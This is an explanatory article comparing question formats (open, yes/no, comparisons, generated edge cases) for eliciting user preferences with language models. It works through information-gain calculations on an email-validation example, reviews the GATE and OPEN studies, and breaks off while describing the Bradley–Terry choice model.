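# Comparing question formats for finding out what a user wants: open questions, yes/no questions, comparisons and generated examples

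## What a question can reveal about a task

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out how they want something done. Statisticians, roboticists and designers of recommender systems worked on it long before people began giving tasks to language models. An instruction such as "pick news I would like" or "reject invalid email addresses" leaves most of the decisions open, and a model that carries it out without asking has to guess the rest from what people usually want. To learn what this user wants, a system can ask for a description in the user's own words, ask a yes/no question, offer a choice between two options, or invent a borderline case and ask the user to judge it. These formats differ in how much an answer can reveal and how much effort it takes to give one.

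### Tasks, specifications and predictors

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) defines terms that cover all of these formats. A task is a function f that maps inputs x to outputs y and depends on the user. Recommending articles to Pat and recommending articles to Avery are different tasks, because one may want an article that the other doesn't. Users can rarely write f down, but they can supply a task specification s, which consists of the answers, labels or descriptions from which a model infers how to do the task. An elicitation policy determines what to ask next, given the answers so far. A written prompt also counts as a policy, with the single question "what do you want?" A predictor then uses the finished specification to estimate how the user would judge new inputs. This estimate of f is written f̂(s). In the paper's main experiment,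 GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, both asked the questions and made the predictions.

A good policy obtains specifications that cost little and leave little disagreement between user and predictor. Formally, it minimises

E[ α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)) ]

The expectation E runs over users and over the specifications that the policy might obtain from each of them. C(s) is the cost of the specification, for instance the number of words the user typed. A(f, f̂(s)) is the distance between the user's judgements and the predictor's, so a lower value is better; one choice is the average gap between f(x) and f̂(x) over some population of inputs. The weights α and β set the exchange rate between effort and error. (The paper also has an informal version, which rewards alignment and subtracts cost, and there the two letters trade places.)

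Li and colleagues gave every participant five minutes and compared the disagreement that remained, rather than optimising this expression directly. This avoids having to choose α and β, which seems hard to do. It also makes the result depend on the time limit, since a format that takes longer to produce useful information might do better after twenty minutes than after five.

### The formats, in terms of email addresses

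One of the three tasks in that study, deciding whether a string of characters is a valid email address, is a convenient running example. The aim is to reproduce the user's own judgement, even where it differs from the official standard. Suppose the system knows that the user accepts ann@example.com, but doesn't know whether the user accepts a plus sign (ann+news@example.com), an underscore (ann_lee@example.com) or a subdomain, which is an extra label in front of the main domain (ann@mail.example.com).

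- An open question is one that the user answers in their own words: "What makes an address valid?"
- A yes/no question concerns a general rule or attribute: "May an address contain a plus sign?"
- A feature question concerns whether, or how much, a named property matters: "Does the length of an address matter to you?" A yes tells the system to look at length but not where the limit lies.
- A comparison shows two options and asks which the user prefers: "Which looks more like a valid address, ann+news@example.com or ann_lee@example.com?"
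- A generated example is a concrete input that the system invents for the user to accept, reject or label: "Should a checker accept ann+news@example.com?" It is an edge case if the system chose it because plausible versions of the task disagree about it. Here ann@example.com would be a generated example but no edge case, since every version still in play accepts it.

Li and colleagues tested open questions, yes/no questions and edge cases, each against older methods. They let users add as much detail as they liked in every condition, so an answer to a yes/no question could contain more than a yes or a no. They instructed GPT-4 to generate "the most informative" question or edge case beyond what the conversation had already covered. GPT-4 had to judge what was informative, and the procedure did not measure how informative its questions or edge cases were.

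### Counting the bits

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible versions of the task have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which equals log₂ n for n equally likely versions. Three independent rules, each as likely to hold as not, make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely versions of the email task, or 3 bits of uncertainty. An answer that narrows the eight versions to two removes 2 of those bits and leaves 1.

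The system has to choose its question before it knows the answer. It therefore averages over the answers it might get, weighting each by its probability, and the result is the expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | answer to q) ]

Here q is the question and θ stands for whichever version of the task the user has in mind. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, take the measure from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that they trace to Lindley's work of 1956 and that treats each question as an experiment whose outcome is the user's reply. The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to work with:

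EIG(q) = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | θ) ]

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn what a person wants. In *Asking Easy Questions*, they interpret the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the reply and the second as the person's uncertainty about how to reply. A good question has a large first term and a small second term. The gains for the eight versions of the email task are as follows.

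| Question | Assumption about the user | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: may an address contain a plus sign? | Always answers correctly | 1 bit |
| The same | Gets one answer in ten wrong | 0.53 bits |
| Edge case: accept ann+news_eu@example.com? | Accepts it only if plus signs and underscores are both fine | 0.81 bits |
| Comparison: ann+news@example.com or ann_lee@example.com? | Chooses at random if both or neither are acceptable | 0.5 bits |
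| The same, with a "no difference" option | Uses the option whenever both or neither are acceptable | 1.5 bits |
| Open: what makes an address valid? | States all three rules | 3 bits |
| The same | Mentions each rule half the time; silence tells nothing | 1.5 bits |

A reliable answer to the yes/no question cuts the eight versions of the task to four, and no two-way question can do better. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when all versions are equally likely, the best question with a given number of possible answers splits the versions into groups of equal size.

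Errors cost more than one might expect. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the formula for a yes/no question whose answer comes out flipped with probability ε:

EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

H_b(x) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability x, and p is the chance that the true answer is yes. If p is one half and ε is one tenth, the question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Errors in a tenth of the answers remove nearly half the information because the system cannot tell which answers are wrong. In the study by Grand and colleagues, pairs of people played a cooperative form of the board game Battleship, in which one player can see the hidden ships and answers the other's yes/no questions. People answered 92.5% of 931 such questions correctly, which by the formula gives 0.62 bits for an evenly balanced question. These were factual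 questions about a board the answerer could see, so answers about one's own half-formed rules may well be less accurate.

The edge case falls short for a different reason. Only a quarter of the versions accept ann+news_eu@example.com, so the likely answer is rejection, which gives just 0.42 bits because it leaves six versions possible. Acceptance would give 2 bits. Adding a subdomain to the same address lowers the expected gain to 0.54 bits. A tricky address can therefore be a poor question, while the plainer ann+news@example.com, with one doubtful feature, gives a full bit.

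The second term of the formula reduces the gain from a forced comparison. Half of all users accept exactly one of the two addresses and pick it. The others accept both or neither, so they choose at random. The reply has 1 bit of uncertainty, but half a bit of this comes from the random choices, which leaves a gain of 0.5 bits. In the extreme case, a choice between ann+news@example.com and ann+shop@example.com, everyone chooses at random and the gain is zero, however unpredictable the answers. Volume removal, a popular way of selecting comparisons, does not account for this. It aims to rule out as many candidate preferences as possible, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options is a global optimum for it. They give the example of a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move, with anything from 0 to 10 metres per second possible. In theory the ideal split is a choice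 between 4.9 and 5.1, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Treating every choice as either certain or random is a simplification. Choice models such as the Bradley–Terry model, which Handa and colleagues use, let the chance of picking the better option rise gradually with its advantage.

A "no difference" option means indifferent users no longer have to pick at random, and it triples the expected gain to 1.5 bits if they choose it every time. The model of Bıyık and colleagues doesn't assume that they do. It includes a parameter for the smallest difference a person perceives, and at the value used in their simulations, someone who is exactly indifferent chooses "About Equal" only 46% of the time. If the indifferent half of the email users behaved like that and the rest always named the address they accept, the expected gain would fall to 0.78 bits, which is still more than the 0.5 bits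 without the option. In the simulations of *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), with 100 artificial users, learning from the "About Equal" replies worked better than discarding them in three of four robot tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

An open question can reveal far more than any other format, but the amount it will actually reveal is the hardest to predict. What the user leaves out can also be informative, depending on how the user talks. If someone always mentions what is forbidden and never what is allowed, their answer conveys all 3 bits even when it leaves rules out, provided the predictor knows about the habit.

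All these figures assume that a user is equally likely to accept or reject each rule, and that the rules are independent. If nine people in ten rejected plus signs, a perfect answer about plus signs would be worth 0.47 bits, because the system could usually have guessed it. Across the three tasks of Li and colleagues, people's judgements of a test case had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, which lies between that example and even odds. Rules also tend to be correlated in practice. A lenient user probably accepts both plus signs and underscores, so the system starts with less than 3 bits to learn, and an answer about one rule gives some information about the other.

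### What kind of information comes back

Questions that yield the same number of bits can still give different kinds of information. A comparison shows how the user judges one example relative to another. Suppose the user compares the plus-sign, underscore and subdomain addresses in all three possible pairs, can answer "no difference", and makes no mistakes. The replies provide 2.75 of the 3 bits needed. The last quarter of a bit is missing because a user who accepts all three addresses and a user who accepts none would both answer "no difference" every time. One absolute judgement on any of the addresses would distinguish them, as would comparing any of the addresses with ann@example.com, which the user is already known to accept.

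Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, study the general problem of learning to separate positive items from negative ones using both direct labels and judgements about which of two items is more likely to be positive. Their algorithm uses the comparisons to sort the items, then looks for the point in the order where the negatives stop and the positives start. Only labels can locate that point, but few are needed. In a perfectly ordered list of 1,000 items, about ten would be enough, because each label halves the range left to search. Since both comparisons and labels contain errors, the algorithm works with groups of neighbouring items and takes a majority vote over several labels per group. The number of labels then no longer grows with the complexity of the rule to be learned. However, the total number of questions may not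 fall. Under one of the two noise conditions that Xu and colleagues analyse, it stays at the same order of magnitude as with labels alone, so the gain there comes from replacing hard questions with easier ones.

Yes/no questions and open questions mostly elicit rules, whereas generated examples elicit judgements on single instances. A correct rule covers many email addresses. But one participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted user@domain.edu. A predictor that took the stated rule literally would have got that address wrong. The judgement on the instance is better evidence of what this person wants, but it covers only one address, and the predictor has to infer how far it applies to others. If a user rejects ann+news_eu@example.com, the rejection does not show whether they objected to the plus sign or the underscore.

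Answers about rules can also be misread. Another participant answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and then accepted user@domain.edu. The two answers are compatible, because someone who thinks a period unnecessary can still accept an address that has one. Li and colleagues nevertheless count the first answer as noise, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model they tried as an alternative predictor, predicted from it that the user would reject the address. If the user meant it that way, the answer was sound information that the predictor misinterpreted. The expected gain leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes an ideal reader.

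Questions also differ in answerability, which is whether the user has the knowledge and the words to answer reliably. To answer "May an address have a subdomain?", a user must know what "subdomain" means. Li and colleagues evidently did not assume that users would, since their instructions explained the term with a worked example before the email task began. Users can judge an example such as ann@mail.example.com without that explanation.

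### Seconds, and what a bit is worth

If one question takes far longer to answer than another, the right rate for comparing them is bits per second, not bits per question. Suppose an open question takes a user four times as long to answer as a yes/no question. A perfect yes/no question yields 1 bit, so the open question would have to yield 4 bits to match its rate, and the whole email example contains only 3. If one yes/no answer in ten is wrong, the open question needs only 2.1 bits. A user who states all three rules provides more than that, so a modest change in the error rate can reverse the ranking, though a user who mentions only half of them still provides too little.

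Counting questions can mislead in practice too. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that has to work out which of several similar objects its user has in mind. On one of its three test sets, in the searches where the robot asked anything, a method with open questions asked 1.2 questions on average, against 2.2 for a method with yes/no questions. Yet the replies came to about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per search with the open questions and about 4 with the yes/no questions. A language model played the user, and reply length is only a rough measure of a person's time.

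Li and colleagues and Handa and colleagues both account for time by plotting the predictor's improvement against the minutes elapsed and measuring the area under the curve. If two methods reach the same final result, the quicker one scores higher. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected gain, and the robot stops when even the best remaining question comes out below zero. Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness in the same way, but their experiments use a constant penalty, so the choice of question depends only on how many bits it is expected to yield. They recognize that the most informative question would then list every candidate and ask the user to point to the right one. For example, "Which of these eight sets of rules is yours?" would yield the full 3 bits, but most people would find it tedious to read.

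Some users will not answer a question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for this with an "effective" expected information gain, which includes the probability of a response and lets that probability depend on the number of alternatives in the question. If silence carries no information, a 1.5-bit question that two in three users answer yields 1 bit on average.

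The objective at the start of this section measures disagreement rather than bits. Suppose that one incoming address in ten has a plus sign and four in ten have a subdomain, never both. A predictor that guesses blindly is wrong on half of each group. Asking about plus signs then removes 5 percentage points of disagreement and asking about subdomains removes 20, although each answer gives exactly 1 bit. *SAILOR* (2026), a system that questions a user to recover the missing parameters of an optimisation problem, handles this by multiplying the expected reduction in entropy by a weight for the parameter's importance. By default, half of that weight is fixed and half grows with importance, so an unimportant parameter ranks lower but is not excluded.

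Decision theorists go further and value information only for what it contributes to a later decision. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that expected information gain needs a defined target and the value of information needs a specified decision, but an open-ended conversation may have neither. The email example had a target only because three unknowns were specified at the start. A user who answers the open question with "and nothing longer than twenty characters" adds a rule that none of the eight versions contained. A yes/no question about plus signs will not reveal that rule unless the user volunteers it, and the 3 bits listed for the open question in the table do not include it.

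## Open questions, yes/no questions and generated examples in one experiment

How much people reveal in practice depends on what they can recall, how much they are willing to type and how well the predictor interprets their answers. Li and colleagues measured this with 388 people, who each spent five minutes specifying a task in one of six ways. In three of these, GPT-4 wrote open questions, yes/no questions or examples during the conversation. The researchers call these three methods generative active task elicitation (GATE).

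GATE combines the strengths of prompting and active learning. People who write a prompt can express anything, but nobody helps them notice what they have left out. In active learning, a system picks examples for the user to label and can base each choice on earlier answers, but the user can reply only with labels. A language model can respond to earlier answers and also accept replies in any form. In the paper's opening illustration, an invented user writes a prompt about liking science and disliking finance but forgets to mention tennis. When GPT-4 asks about hobbies, the user mentions playing tennis and reading a lot about it.

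### Participants, tasks and baselines

Li and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them an average of $12 an hour. For the email task, they also recruited from computer science programmes at American universities. Each participant worked on one task with one method, then judged a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted these judgements. Li and colleagues registered the experiments and analyses in advance.

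The three tasks were meant to be hard to specify for different reasons. In the articles task, participants decided whether they would like to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine pieces, given the website, the title and a one-paragraph description. In the moral task, they judged whether it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 situations, which Li and colleagues wrote with a range of ethical theories in mind. In the email task, they decided whether each of 54 strings looked like a reasonably well-formatted address. The strings covered features such as special characters, foreign letters, length and subdomains.

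The number of participants per method and task was as follows.

| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Yes/no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Generated examples | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| User-written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | 31 | – | – |

The last three rows are the baselines. Two of them, the labelling methods, need a large stock of real examples. Li and colleagues had one only for the article task, a Microsoft collection of 160,000 news items. User-written prompts are therefore the only baseline in the moral and email tasks.

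For pool-based active learning, Li and colleagues sorted the news items into 15 clusters of similar texts and showed the participant an item from each cluster in turn. This guarantees variety, but the choice of item does not depend on the participant's earlier answers, as it usually would in active learning. In previous tests with simulated users, they found that picking items at random, picking the items a model was least sure about, and picking for variety all performed about equally well. They used an older GPT-3 model to find the uncertain items because GPT-4 did not provide the necessary probabilities. The baseline shows what labelling a varied set of real articles achieves in five minutes, but a better selection method might achieve more.

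The prompt baseline is stronger than the one-line instruction that people often give a chatbot. Participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph. They were asked for as much detail as possible and told that a test would follow. In the email task, they were also advised to think about which characters are allowed and in what positions.

### The instructions and some real exchanges

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instruction for open questions and yes/no questions, except for the name of the question type. They described the aim, inserted the conversation so far and asked for the most informative question of that type. The question had to address something new, be "bite-sized" and avoid unexplained jargon. Because the instructions were so similar, it is unusually easy to attribute differences in the results to the question format.

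The instruction for generated examples differed in more ways. It was to produce "a potential edge case", and it included a sample but no rules about size or jargon. Nearly everyone would accept the sample for the email task, username@example.com, so it is not an edge case in the sense used here. In the articles task, the instructions for all three formats included extra advice to prefer breadth to depth and never assume that an answer is complete. The moral and email instructions had no such advice, so this difference may explain part of the better results for articles.

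Li and colleagues had also tried letting users converse freely with GPT-4, but it began to repeat itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and strayed from the task. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems.

In a real conversation excerpted in the 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 asked a yes/no question about whether the email task should allow subdomains or special characters such as "+" and "_". The participant replied that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not. In the earlier example with eight versions of the email task, this single reply would have provided all 3 bits. GPT-4 had combined several questions into one, and the participant, who was free to elaborate, answered each part.

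Generated examples took longer to get the same information. Another participant rejected user.name+alias@example.co.uk, possibly because of the dot, the plus sign or the ending. The participant then accepted three addresses: user_name-123@example.org, one with a subdomain, and finally user.name@123-example.com. The last answer ruled out the dot, but after four judgements the plus sign and the ending were both still possible reasons for the first rejection.

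The open question in this task was about which special characters an email address should allow and where they should go. The participant wrote "A dot separating name". This reply gives the predictor little information about plus signs or underscores, unless the predictor treats silence as rejection. When asked next about numbers and capitals, the participant wrote that there should be no capital letters because email should be "insensitive to that". This could mean that a checker should reject capitals or that it should ignore case. These excerpts are only illustrations, but they show how an open question can provide less information than a yes/no question when the user answers briefly.

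In the moral task, the yes/no questions and the generated examples were hard to tell apart. One yes/no question was whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child, and one generated example was about stealing from a large corporation to feed one's family. In both cases, participants judged a concrete situation and added reasons. One explained that stealing was acceptable to feed a family but not to get back at the corporation. If most of the yes/no questions were like the one about bread, the experiment was unlikely to find a large difference between the two formats in this task.

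### How the predictions were scored

For each test case, GPT-4 stated the probability that the user would answer yes. Li and colleagues define p(correct) as the probability this implies for the user's actual answer. Suppose GPT-4 gives 0.9 to an address that the user accepts, 0.4 to one that the user rejects, and 0.3 to one that the user accepts. The values of p(correct) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. If the average was 0.5 before the conversation, the user's answers in the conversation raised it by 0.1.

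To get the area under the curve, they repeat this calculation for the conversation as it stood after each minute. Suppose one format improves the average by 0.06 after one minute, by 0.09 after two, and by 0.10 from the third minute on. Another adds 0.02 each minute and also reaches 0.10 after five. If straight lines connect the points, starting from zero, the areas are 0.40 and 0.25, so the first format scores 60% higher.

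The measured time excludes the time users spent waiting for GPT-4, so a five-minute session may contain less than five minutes of the user's own time. In these cases, Li and colleagues extend the last value to the five-minute mark. They do not explain how they count a half-written prompt in the curve, which matters because a person may think for two minutes before typing anything useful.

Li and colleagues also report the average p(correct) at the end of the five minutes. The GATE formats generally still beat the baselines, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues infer that predictions improve quickly with the GATE formats and then level off. Some of the formats' advantage in the main results therefore comes from improving predictions sooner.

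The experiment used p(correct) instead of plain accuracy because p(correct) takes the predictor's uncertainty into account. In pilot tests, GPT-4 gave the same answer for the whole test set when it was forced to answer yes or no. However, p(correct) rewards overconfidence. If a user has a 70% chance of liking an article, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a prediction of 1 has an expected score of 0.7. A format could therefore raise the score by making GPT-4's predictions more confident, even if GPT-4 had learned nothing more about the user.

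The score also rises if GPT-4 learns only how often the user says yes. If a user likes 4 of the 16 articles, predicting 0.5 for every article gives an average of 0.5, and predicting 0.25 for every article gives 0.625. The second prediction reflects that the user likes few articles, which is useful, but it doesn't show which ones.

A second measure, the AUROC, does not have these problems. For a single user, it is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case the user accepts than to a randomly chosen case the user rejects, so shifting all the probabilities up or down does not change it. On this measure, Li and colleagues found the same general pattern but smaller improvements, especially for open questions. Results also varied much more between participants, and significant differences were harder to establish. They attribute this to GPT-4's difficulty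 in giving comparable probabilities across test cases. Another possible explanation is that open questions helped GPT-4 partly by showing how selective a user was, and did less to help it distinguish the cases that user would accept from those they would reject.

### Results for each task

Li and colleagues tested for significance with permutation tests, which reshuffle participants between two groups and count how often the reshuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. They compared each GATE format with each baseline. They also checked whether GPT-4 predicted better after the conversation than before it, when it could only guess from what people usually want. They show effect sizes in charts, and in the text they mainly discuss the direction and significance of the effects.

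The clearest result comes from the articles task, where open questions did significantly better than user-written prompts, random labelling and pool-based active learning. The two labelling baselines had an advantage because participants judged articles one at a time, as they did in the test. They still did worse, probably because a label on one article gives the predictor little information about the others. A reader who rejects an article on yoga and mental health may dislike yoga, health advice or the website. One participant answering an open question mentioned using Reddit for "extreme fine-tuning" of what they read and disliking generic feeds. GPT-4 has a lot of information about which interests go together, so a remark like this can affect its predictions for many articles.

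In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with user-written prompts than with no information about the user. Li and colleagues say this may be noise, but they also found people whose stated rules differed from their later judgements. One participant, for example, demanded ".com or co.uk" and then accepted a ".edu" address. Without the prompt, GPT-4 would presumably have expected someone to accept an ordinary ".edu" address, so a wrong rule can make predictions worse than having no rule.

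According to the published abstract, GATE with open questions significantly outperformed existing methods in the email task. The only existing method tested in that task was the prompt, which was slightly harmful. Only generated examples improved significantly on no elicitation, so the experiment does not establish that open questions helped.

A mismatch in the instructions may have contributed. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to find out which rules the user believes an address must follow, for example to develop a format checker, but told participants to go by their intuition about which strings look like addresses. One participant, asked about length, answered that "we need" a limit of 128 characters for each half of the address. That sounds like someone designing a system, who may well have judged the test strings by a different standard. Generated examples avoid most of this problem because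 "Should the following be accepted?" is close to the question in the test.

The email result also depends on the predictor. Li and colleagues later gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Open questions again did significantly better than every baseline in the articles task, but results in the email task were weaker, and open questions fell behind. GPT-4o placed more weight on noisy answers, including the reply about periods described earlier. The users' words were the same in both analyses, so the difference is entirely due to how the models interpreted them. A model that is stronger in general doesn't necessarily interpret ambiguous answers better.

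In the moral task, all three GATE formats significantly improved on no elicitation, but none was significantly better than a user-written prompt, and open questions only matched it. People seem able to describe when they would excuse stealing a loaf of bread about as well on their own as with GPT-4's help. Li and colleagues call the task very simplistic, and it may reveal little about moral questions on which people have not yet formed an opinion.

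### Which of the three formats did best?

The preprint and the published paper differ in emphasis. In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues single out yes/no questions, which improved on user-written prompts in every task, though not significantly in the moral one. They count improvements over prompts in 7 of 10 settings by the area under the curve and in 6 of 10 by the absolute score. Three formats and three tasks make only nine settings, and they do not explain the tenth. If yes/no questions improved on prompts every time, the settings without improvement must have used open questions or generated examples.

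In the version published in 2025, Li and colleagues instead emphasise that open questions matched or outperformed every baseline. They add that some other GATE format, which they don't name, also beat the baselines in the articles and email tasks. Each group has the same number of participants in both versions, so only the interpretation appears to have changed. The two claims are compatible, since yes/no questions could be the most consistent format while open questions have the largest advantage in one task. But readers would probably recommend yes/no questions after reading the preprint and open questions after reading the published paper.

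Neither version shows which format is best, because Li and colleagues report no significance tests between the three formats. The tests they did run do not establish a ranking. In the email task, for example, generated examples improved significantly on no elicitation and open questions did not, but this does not show that generated examples were better than open questions. Suppose generated examples improved on no elicitation by 0.05 and open questions by 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02. The first improvement is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is significant, and the second is 1.5 above zero, which is not. The difference between them is 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.028, so chance could easily produce it.

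The groups were also too small to reveal modest differences. With 31 people in each of two groups, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 19 in each, as for open and yes/no questions in the email task, the difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Both are large effects, and two formats would probably differ by less when the same model questions similar people for the same five minutes with almost the same instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited the number of participants, which prevented them from establishing significance in some tasks.

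The email task also mixed participants from Prolific with participants from computer science programmes. In a group of 19, a few extra participants who know the rules for email addresses could shift the average. The paper does not report how many participants of each kind were assigned to each format.

Li and colleagues compared three formats with three baselines for articles and with one baseline in each of the other tasks, which makes 15 tests. They mention no correction for multiple tests, and even if no format had any real effect, we would expect 0.75 false positives at the 5% level. The articles result is less likely to be a false positive than the email result, because open questions beat all three baselines for articles and did so again when GPT-4o read the conversations.

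Finally, participants in all conditions could elaborate freely, so it is hard to tell how much each format contributed. The participant who answered a yes/no question about special characters with three separate rules was in effect answering an open question with hints. The results apply to yes/no questions that people may answer at length, and a form with two buttons would probably have done worse. The same limit applies to generated examples, because a participant who explains a rejection removes the ambiguity that a label alone would leave.

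### Effort, and confidence before and after the test

Li and colleagues asked participants to rate how mentally demanding their method was, on a scale from 1 to 7. People generally found the interactive methods less demanding than writing a prompt, particularly when they labelled examples or answered yes/no questions, but the paper doesn't single out open questions in this way. According to the abstract, interactive elicitation takes less effort than "prompting or example labeling", but the results section lists labelling among the easiest methods. For a designer who wants to spare users effort, the ratings favour yes/no questions and examples over open questions, although open questions had the best predictive results in the articles task.

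Each participant tried only one method, so nobody could compare two. The wording of the rating question also varied, with prompt writers rating the demand of "writing your answer" and everyone else rating the demand of "interacting with the chatbot".

Prompt writers overestimated how well they had covered their preferences. Li and colleagues asked them to rate this coverage before and after they saw the test cases. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in the articles task and from 5.4 to 4.8 in the moral task, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The two questions were worded differently, which may account for some of the drop, but the drop is consistent with people forgetting some of their interests when they write a prompt. The articles came from popular newspapers and magazines and were not meant to be tricky, yet a few of them were enough to remind people of things they had not written down.

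These ratings suggest that examples could help even when the main format is a prompt or an open question, because a user who sees a few concrete cases can more easily notice that the description is incomplete. Li and colleagues did not test this combination, but they did ask participants how much the method had raised considerations that were new to them. GATE formats did this more in the moral and email tasks than in the articles task, which the researchers attribute to trickier and less intuitive edge cases in those two domains.

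If questions make people think of new things, they might also change people's minds, and a format could then score well by making its users easier to predict. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often participants said yes to each test case after a GATE conversation and after writing a prompt, and found that the proportions were about the same. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but not shifts that cancel out because some people became stricter and others more lenient.

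It is harder to rule out that participants were influenced by their earlier answers, which they could look back at while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to go by their intuition wherever it conflicted with what they had written, but could not verify that everyone did. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers would have made the predictor look better than it was.

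### Other models and simulated users

To check whether the findings depend on GPT-4, Li and colleagues repeated part of the articles experiment with Mixtral, one of the best open models of early 2024. They used each model to ask questions and to make predictions, and found that Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4 in both roles. It isn't quite clear which format they tested, since they first describe the questions as open and then list them as yes/no.

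How well a format works depends heavily on the questioner, as one of the Mixtral conversations shows. After a participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about emergency preparedness, disaster response, food storage and water purification. It kept to this theme for more than ten turns, although its instructions recommended breadth. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario. Questions like these would make any format look poor, so comparisons of formats always depend partly on how well the particular model uses them.

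Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could replace people. For the articles task, they gave a language model a short biography; for the moral task, an ethical theory such as Kantianism; and for the email task, an exact pattern for valid addresses. The model then answered five questions in character. In the articles and email tasks, the methods that did better with simulated users generally also did better with people. This did not hold in the moral task, possibly because a label such as "Kantian" leaves out most of what goes into a person's moral judgement.

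The agreement in the first two tasks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each comparison has only one data point per method. A simulated user with an exact pattern for valid addresses also has a complete and consistent set of rules, which the human participants lacked. It will never require ".com" and then accept ".edu", so it cannot reproduce the errors that made prompts harmful. Li and colleagues told the simulated users to answer as briefly as possible. This prevents the long-winded replies to open questions that Kwon and colleagues observed in simulated but not real users, but it also suppresses the elaborations that made some human yes/no answers so informative.

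A search for replications of the three-way comparison with human participants and models from 2025 or 2026 found none. Some later work builds on GATE by training the questioner. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) start from models with about 7 billion parameters and have them hold ten conversations with a simulated user for each combination of task and persona. GPT-4 supplies an ideal response, and Dou and Liu train the model to prefer the conversation that makes this response most likely over the one that makes it least likely. They report an improvement of 9.32% over earlier methods, with GPT-4 also judging the final responses. Their experiments compare ways of training a questioner without fixing the question format, so they do not show whether a trained model should ask open questions, ask yes/no questions or generate examples.

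## Comparisons chosen by expected information, against open questions

Li and colleagues let GPT-4 judge which question would be most informative. The same four researchers then worked with Handa and others to build OPEN ("Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language"), a system that calculates this instead. Handa and colleagues tested OPEN's comparisons against questions that GPT-4 wrote unaided, including open ones. All their results come from the 2023 model GPT-4.

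Statistical methods for choosing questions need a list of the features that might matter, which is hard to write by hand for something like news. GPT-4 can produce such a list and phrase a question well, but it is poor at tracking what is still uncertain about a user's preferences. In OPEN, GPT-4 supplies the features and the wording, while a Bayesian model tracks the user's likely preferences and chooses the questions.

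### From ten topics to one question

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendation. They first asked GPT-4 for ten topics that might affect which article someone reads, ordered from most to least likely to be of interest. The topics included politics, sports, travel, cooking and education. GPT-4 had to leave out any topic on which the user's preference would be obvious, since a question about it would reveal almost nothing.

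The Bayesian model describes a user by ten weights, θ, one per topic. A weight is positive if the topic attracts the user and negative if it puts the user off. The model represents an article x as ten numbers, φ(x), which rate each topic's prominence from 0 (absent) to 1 (very prominent). The article's appeal, θ · φ(x), is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its topic's weight.

Before the first answer, OPEN gives every weight a bell curve centred on zero, so the user is as likely to like politics as to dislike it. GPT-4's ordering of the topics affects only the width of the curve, so it is in effect a guess about where people differ most. The scaling factor for the topic in position i is 1.2 − 0.12i, which gives 1.2 for the top topic and 0.12 for the last if the count starts at zero. If it started at one, the last topic would have no spread, and no answer could change its weight.

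Each option in a comparison contains two topics. Ten topics make 45 possible options and 990 pairs of different options, few enough to calculate the expected information gain of every pair and ask the best one. In 360 of these pairs, the two options share a topic, which cancels out. For example, "science and travel" against "science and cooking" is a choice between travel and cooking. At the start, neither option in any pair is the favourite, so the pairs differ only in how noisy the answer would be. The answer is least noisy when the two options are likely to differ most in appeal, so in theory the opening question uses the four topics at the top of the list.

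GPT-4 then puts the chosen pair into words and invents an example article for each option, with a title and a one-sentence description. The user clicks option A or option B. A user may reject an option because its invented title is dull, even though they like the topic, and OPEN would still count the click as evidence about the topic.

### What one answer changes

To learn from a click, OPEN needs a rule that links weights to choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

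P(user picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b)

The chance of picking a depends only on the difference in appeal, d. It is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, 88% when d is 2 and 98% when d is 4.

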